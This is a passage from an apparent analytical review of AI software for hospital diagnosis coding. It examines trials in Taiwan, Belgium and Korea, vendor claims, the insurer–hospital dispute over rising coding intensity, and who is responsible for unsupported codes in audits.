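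Most participants in these experiments assessed 25 cases or fewer, although the endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions saw about 500 each. A coder, by contrast, may review 25 codes in one or two records, day after day. With that much practice, coders could learn which explanations to distrust, or could stop reading them. Coders may also see more errors. The skin model was wrong about one image in six, while PLM-ICD's suggestions for MIMIC-IV patients disagreed with the hospital's codes 38% of the time. Coders who see that many errors may stay more alert than the clinicians in these experiments did, or may stop using the tool.

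A trial in coding could test both sides of the argument by sorting the model's wrong suggestions into two groups beforehand. The first would contain errors that coders can spot from the displayed passage, such as a pneumonia code next to "Chest CT excluded pneumonia", and the second would contain errors that the passage appears to support well. Explanations should reduce acceptance in the first group if they help mainly by making checking easier, and increase it in the second if they mainly persuade. Both could happen in the same trial, and the overall effect would then depend on which kind of error the model makes more often.

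## Evidence from hospitals, audits and payers

None of the hospitals described here has run such a trial, but several have used coding software on real patients' records. Their results show how people check the software when payment depends on the codes.

### Three models in daily use in Kaohsiung

Dai and colleagues tested three models in routine coding at the Kaohsiung hospital from October to December 2024. A rotating schedule, randomised by week, assigned each coder to code by hand or with one of the models. The coders knew when they were using a model but not which one. Ten certified coders completed 10,688 usable records in 13 weeks. An eleventh, who was close to retirement, didn't want to use the new screen and withdrew.

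Coders were faster with every model than by hand, but the time they saved did not follow the models' accuracy:

| Model | Precision on the trial's records | Recall | Rank by time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedGPT-2 | 70% | 42% | 1 |
| BioMistral | 78% | 73% | 2 |
| Hierarchical attention network (HAN) | 34% | 17% | 3 |

BioMistral made the best suggestions but did not save coders the most time. One possible reason is that coders finish a short list sooner. By these figures, PubMedGPT-2 suggested about six codes for every ten correct ones and BioMistral about nine, so coders had less to check with PubMedGPT-2 but more to find for themselves. If they didn't look for the missing codes, they would have finished quickly but left codes out. Timing may also have affected the results, because a national change of ICD version ended the trial early and left the schedule unbalanced, and Dai and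 colleagues did not adjust for the week in which each record was coded.

The paper states that coders maintained their accuracy, but its accuracy figures measure the models and don't compare coders' final codes with and without the software. If the models were scored against the codes that coders saved, a wrong suggestion that a coder accepted would have counted as correct.

The share of records coded with software rose from 37% in October to 91% in December. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign of growing familiarity and trust, but coders were supposed to use the software on a schedule, which may explain part of the rise. In 1,947 short satisfaction surveys, coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied than the most senior ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that experienced coders can use the suggestions to verify their own judgement, while junior coders are unsure how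 to judge them. The study had only ten coders, so the evidence for a difference by experience is weak.

Only HAN highlighted key terms, so its poor accuracy also obscures any effect of the highlights on coding time.

BioMistral also had gaps that highlights could not have shown. It could not suggest the code for a past COVID-19 infection, because that code did not occur in its training records. At the second hospital, in Taitung, its best version had an F1 of 0.636, compared with 0.779 in Kaohsiung, so coders there would have had more to correct.

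### Reviewing higher severity in Liège

In Belgium, the severity of patients' illnesses affects how much money a hospital receives. In *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo compared codes assigned by human coders with codes produced by Solventum 360, a commercial program, for 18,515 stays at the university hospital in Liège in 2025. Both sets of codes led to the same Diagnosis Related Group for 10,312 stays, or 56%.

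The researchers then selected 2,563 cases in which the software's codes gave a higher severity, and 25 professional coders checked whether the software's diagnoses were real. The coders found many of them clinically valid, but Heirman and colleagues don't report how many, and a hospital would need that number to decide how closely to check the software. The coders evidently rejected some of the diagnoses, because the researchers conclude that the software is unreliable on its own, as well as that human coding alone is incomplete.

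The study's reviewers left out at least 5,640 other stays in which the two sets of codes led to different groups. In some of these, the human coders may have recorded too much and the software may have been right to record less. A hospital that reviews only cases in which the software's codes indicate more severe illness will find codes its coders missed but leave their unsupported ones in place.

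Heirman and colleagues estimate the benefit at 15% more "justified capacity", or 7.67 beds. That percentage must be relative to a small base, because 18,515 stays averaging 5.79 days would fill about 294 beds over a year, and 7.67 beds is less than 3% of that.

The study shows that coders reviewing finished work can find real omissions with a program's help. It did not compare reviews with and without displayed evidence.

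### Fifty errors among 576 flags in Korea

Shin and Hwang (2026) ran the Korean rule-based screen for a year at an 820-bed hospital. Korea's insurance review agency approves certain diagnoses by criteria that differ from the national coding guidelines, and it often refuses payment for conditions such as acute kidney injury and malnutrition. The refusals arrive 9 to 18 months after discharge. After repeated refusals, coders become cautious and record less severe codes.

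The hospital therefore turned the agency's criteria into 96 decision rules. Each night a program gathers the data that the rules need, and each morning coders receive an email listing the records to review. How often a flag was right depended heavily on what the rules were checking:

| Type of check | Flags | Errors confirmed by coders | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a condition was present on admission | 82 | 20 | 24% |
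| Stays with unusual costs | 134 | 17 | 13% |
| Diagnoses that the agency often refuses | 360 | 13 | 4% |

Coders spent an estimated 1 to 1.5 hours a week reviewing the flags, or roughly 60 to 95 minutes per confirmed error. If every flag took equally long, finding an error took 22 to 33 minutes with the checks in the first row and two and a half to almost four hours with those in the last row. The hospital could save most of this time by dropping the checks in the last row, but it would miss 13 of the 50 errors, probably including some that the agency would have refused to pay for.

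The coders dismissed 526 flags, so they were willing to disagree with the software. Shin and Hwang did not measure whether any of those dismissals were mistakes, or how many errors remained among the 16,562 items that the rules didn't flag. They also acknowledge that the results need checking against the agency's own decisions.

Rules have an advantage over a prediction model here because the rule that produced a flag is a complete and faithful explanation of it, and a coder can check the rule's conditions against the record. The hospital did not compare flags with and without this explanation, so its results can't show whether the explanation helped.

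### How much checking remains

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, published a briefing called *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* in July 2026. It describes software that suggests codes for a coder to review as already widespread in American hospitals. Newer products can assign codes without a coder. The briefing warns that few independent studies have measured how accurate these tools are. It also repeats an unnamed developer's claim of more than 95% accuracy at a five-hospital system, without defining accuracy. GAO presents the briefing as technical background and not as an audit, so including the figure does not confirm it.

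Whether a person still checks the codes depends largely on the type of care. At UC Davis Health in California, software codes some radiology visits without a coder. Tami McMasters Gomez, who runs the department responsible for coding there, says in TechTarget's *Amid staffing shortages, AI becomes medical coding's backup hire* that this work is repetitive and normally needs 12 to 15 full-time staff. She is much less confident about inpatient stays, where one missed or wrong diagnosis can change the payment by $40,000. She expects coders to spend more of their time auditing software, much as some now audit colleagues.

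AKASA, which sells coding software to hospitals, says its new product can fully code an inpatient stay in as little as 90 seconds after discharge with no human intervention (TechTarget, *AKASA launches AI for autonomous mid-cycle coding*). The company says a person typically takes 30 to 60 minutes to do the same work, and that its software matched or exceeded human coders on key measures for most inpatient cases.

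These are the company's own results. The measures include the payment group, the principal diagnosis and whether conditions were present on admission. A stay can be assigned to the right payment group even if several of its secondary codes are wrong, and those errors matter to a researcher who uses the codes to count diseases. The claim also covers only "the bulk" of cases, so the software needs to identify the others and pass them to a person. TechTarget notes that vendors such as AKASA still use human experts to catch errors.

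### The dispute over added diagnoses

American insurers argue that hospitals' software is finding too many diagnoses. The payment for a stay often has several levels, and a single secondary diagnosis can raise it. In the invented discharge note, adding the missed code for hyponatraemia might raise the payment, and the hospital would be entitled to the money because the record documents both the condition and its treatment. The insurers object to diagnoses that appear without the treatment they would expect.

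Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, looked for such cases in claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. In maternity care, they compared the code for anaemia after heavy bleeding (D62) with blood transfusions, a common treatment:

| Hospitals | Admissions with D62, 2022 | Admissions with D62, 2025 | Transfusions, 2022 | Transfusions, 2025 |
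|---|---|---|---|---|
| D62 rose by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The first group started at about half the rate of the others, so part of its increase could be overdue correction. But it ended at one and a half times their rate, which is harder to explain as correction. Transfusions in the first group rose by half, but from such a low level that they account for little of the increase in anaemia codes. Milder anaemia may not need a transfusion.

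The strongest evidence comes from patients' charts. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where D62 had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. However, the insurer chose an extreme outlier and used its own obstetrician, and the published account omits how many charts it reviewed and whether software had suggested the codes.

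The connection with AI is based mainly on timing. Wennberg and colleagues note that coding became more intense while hospitals were adopting AI tools, but they did not compare claims coded with and without the tools. They also cite research that found the same kind of increase between 2012 and 2016, when people did most coding by hand.

In September 2026, the insurers' association published a larger estimate. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that more intense coding cost its members $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports more than 55,000 additional complex cases, or about $11,800 per case. At the hospitals where coding had grown fastest, more bowel operations counted as complex, but intensive care, transfusions and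 repeat operations had not increased.

Hospitals and software companies explain the trend differently. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), published a month before the $942 million estimate, attributes the rise to older and sicker patients and to the shift of simpler care out of hospitals. By its figures, a standard index of how sick hospital patients are rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024. The association also accuses insurers of inflating diagnoses when insurers' own income depends on those diagnoses, and cites an official estimate that this contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), the software companies say their tools correct years of under-documentation.

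An ageing population better explains a gradual rise across the country than a sudden jump at a tenth of hospitals. Under-documentation could explain such a jump, and the Liège reviewers found genuine diagnoses that coders had left out. Finding out how much of the added cost is justified would require checking a random sample of the added codes against the charts and recording which ones software had suggested.

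The hospital association also calls human validation "essential" and stresses that hospitals have a legal duty to code properly. That duty gives hospitals a reason to check suggested codes, but it doesn't show that coders check them well when the list is long.

### Who answers for an unsupported code

Under American payment rules, the provider that submits a claim is responsible for it, whether a person or a program chose the codes. The National Law Review explains that if the record doesn't support a code, the provider may have to return the overpayment. Depending on the circumstances and what the provider knew, the provider may also face penalties under the False Claims Act, the federal law against fraudulent claims on public money.

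The hospital therefore remains responsible to the payer even if it buys software with a high advertised accuracy, though its contract with the vendor might let it recover some of its losses. A coder's approval doesn't remove this responsibility either, since a code that a coder approved without reading the record is just as unsupported as one that nobody reviewed.

### Linked evidence in a later audit

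A link between a code and a passage in the record can be useful long after the first check. When a payer questions a code a year later, the coder probably won't remember the case, and someone has to search the record again. Suppose a payer questions 50 codes, and finding the evidence for each takes 15 minutes without a link and 3 minutes with one. The links would save ten hours, even if they had no effect on which codes the coders accepted.

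Explanations can also help in disputes over refused payments. The AHA complains that some insurers automatically reduce payments without looking at the medical record, which forces hospitals to appeal. A hospital that already has the relevant passages can appeal more cheaply. If software assigned a code without a reviewer, an audit may be the first time anyone reads the evidence for it.

An auditor, like a coder checking a single code, doesn't need a faithful explanation, but the passage shown does have to be the right kind of evidence. A doctor's note of "acute blood loss anaemia" matches D62, but the insurer's auditors applied clinical criteria, so they would also want to see the patient's blood results and treatment. Gale, an editor at the trade publication HealthLeaders, advises hospitals to review software's output as rigorously as manual coding and to make sure new tools tie severity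 to objective clinical indicators, which a display that quotes only the name of the diagnosis would not do.

When a coder decides on a code, the hospital should save the link between the code and its supporting text, along with the version of the note and a record of what the coder accepted or changed. If the hospital waits until the payer questions the code and then asks a language model to justify it, the model may find plausible support even for a wrong code. Saved links won't make an unsupported code defensible, though, because an auditor can read the rest of the note.
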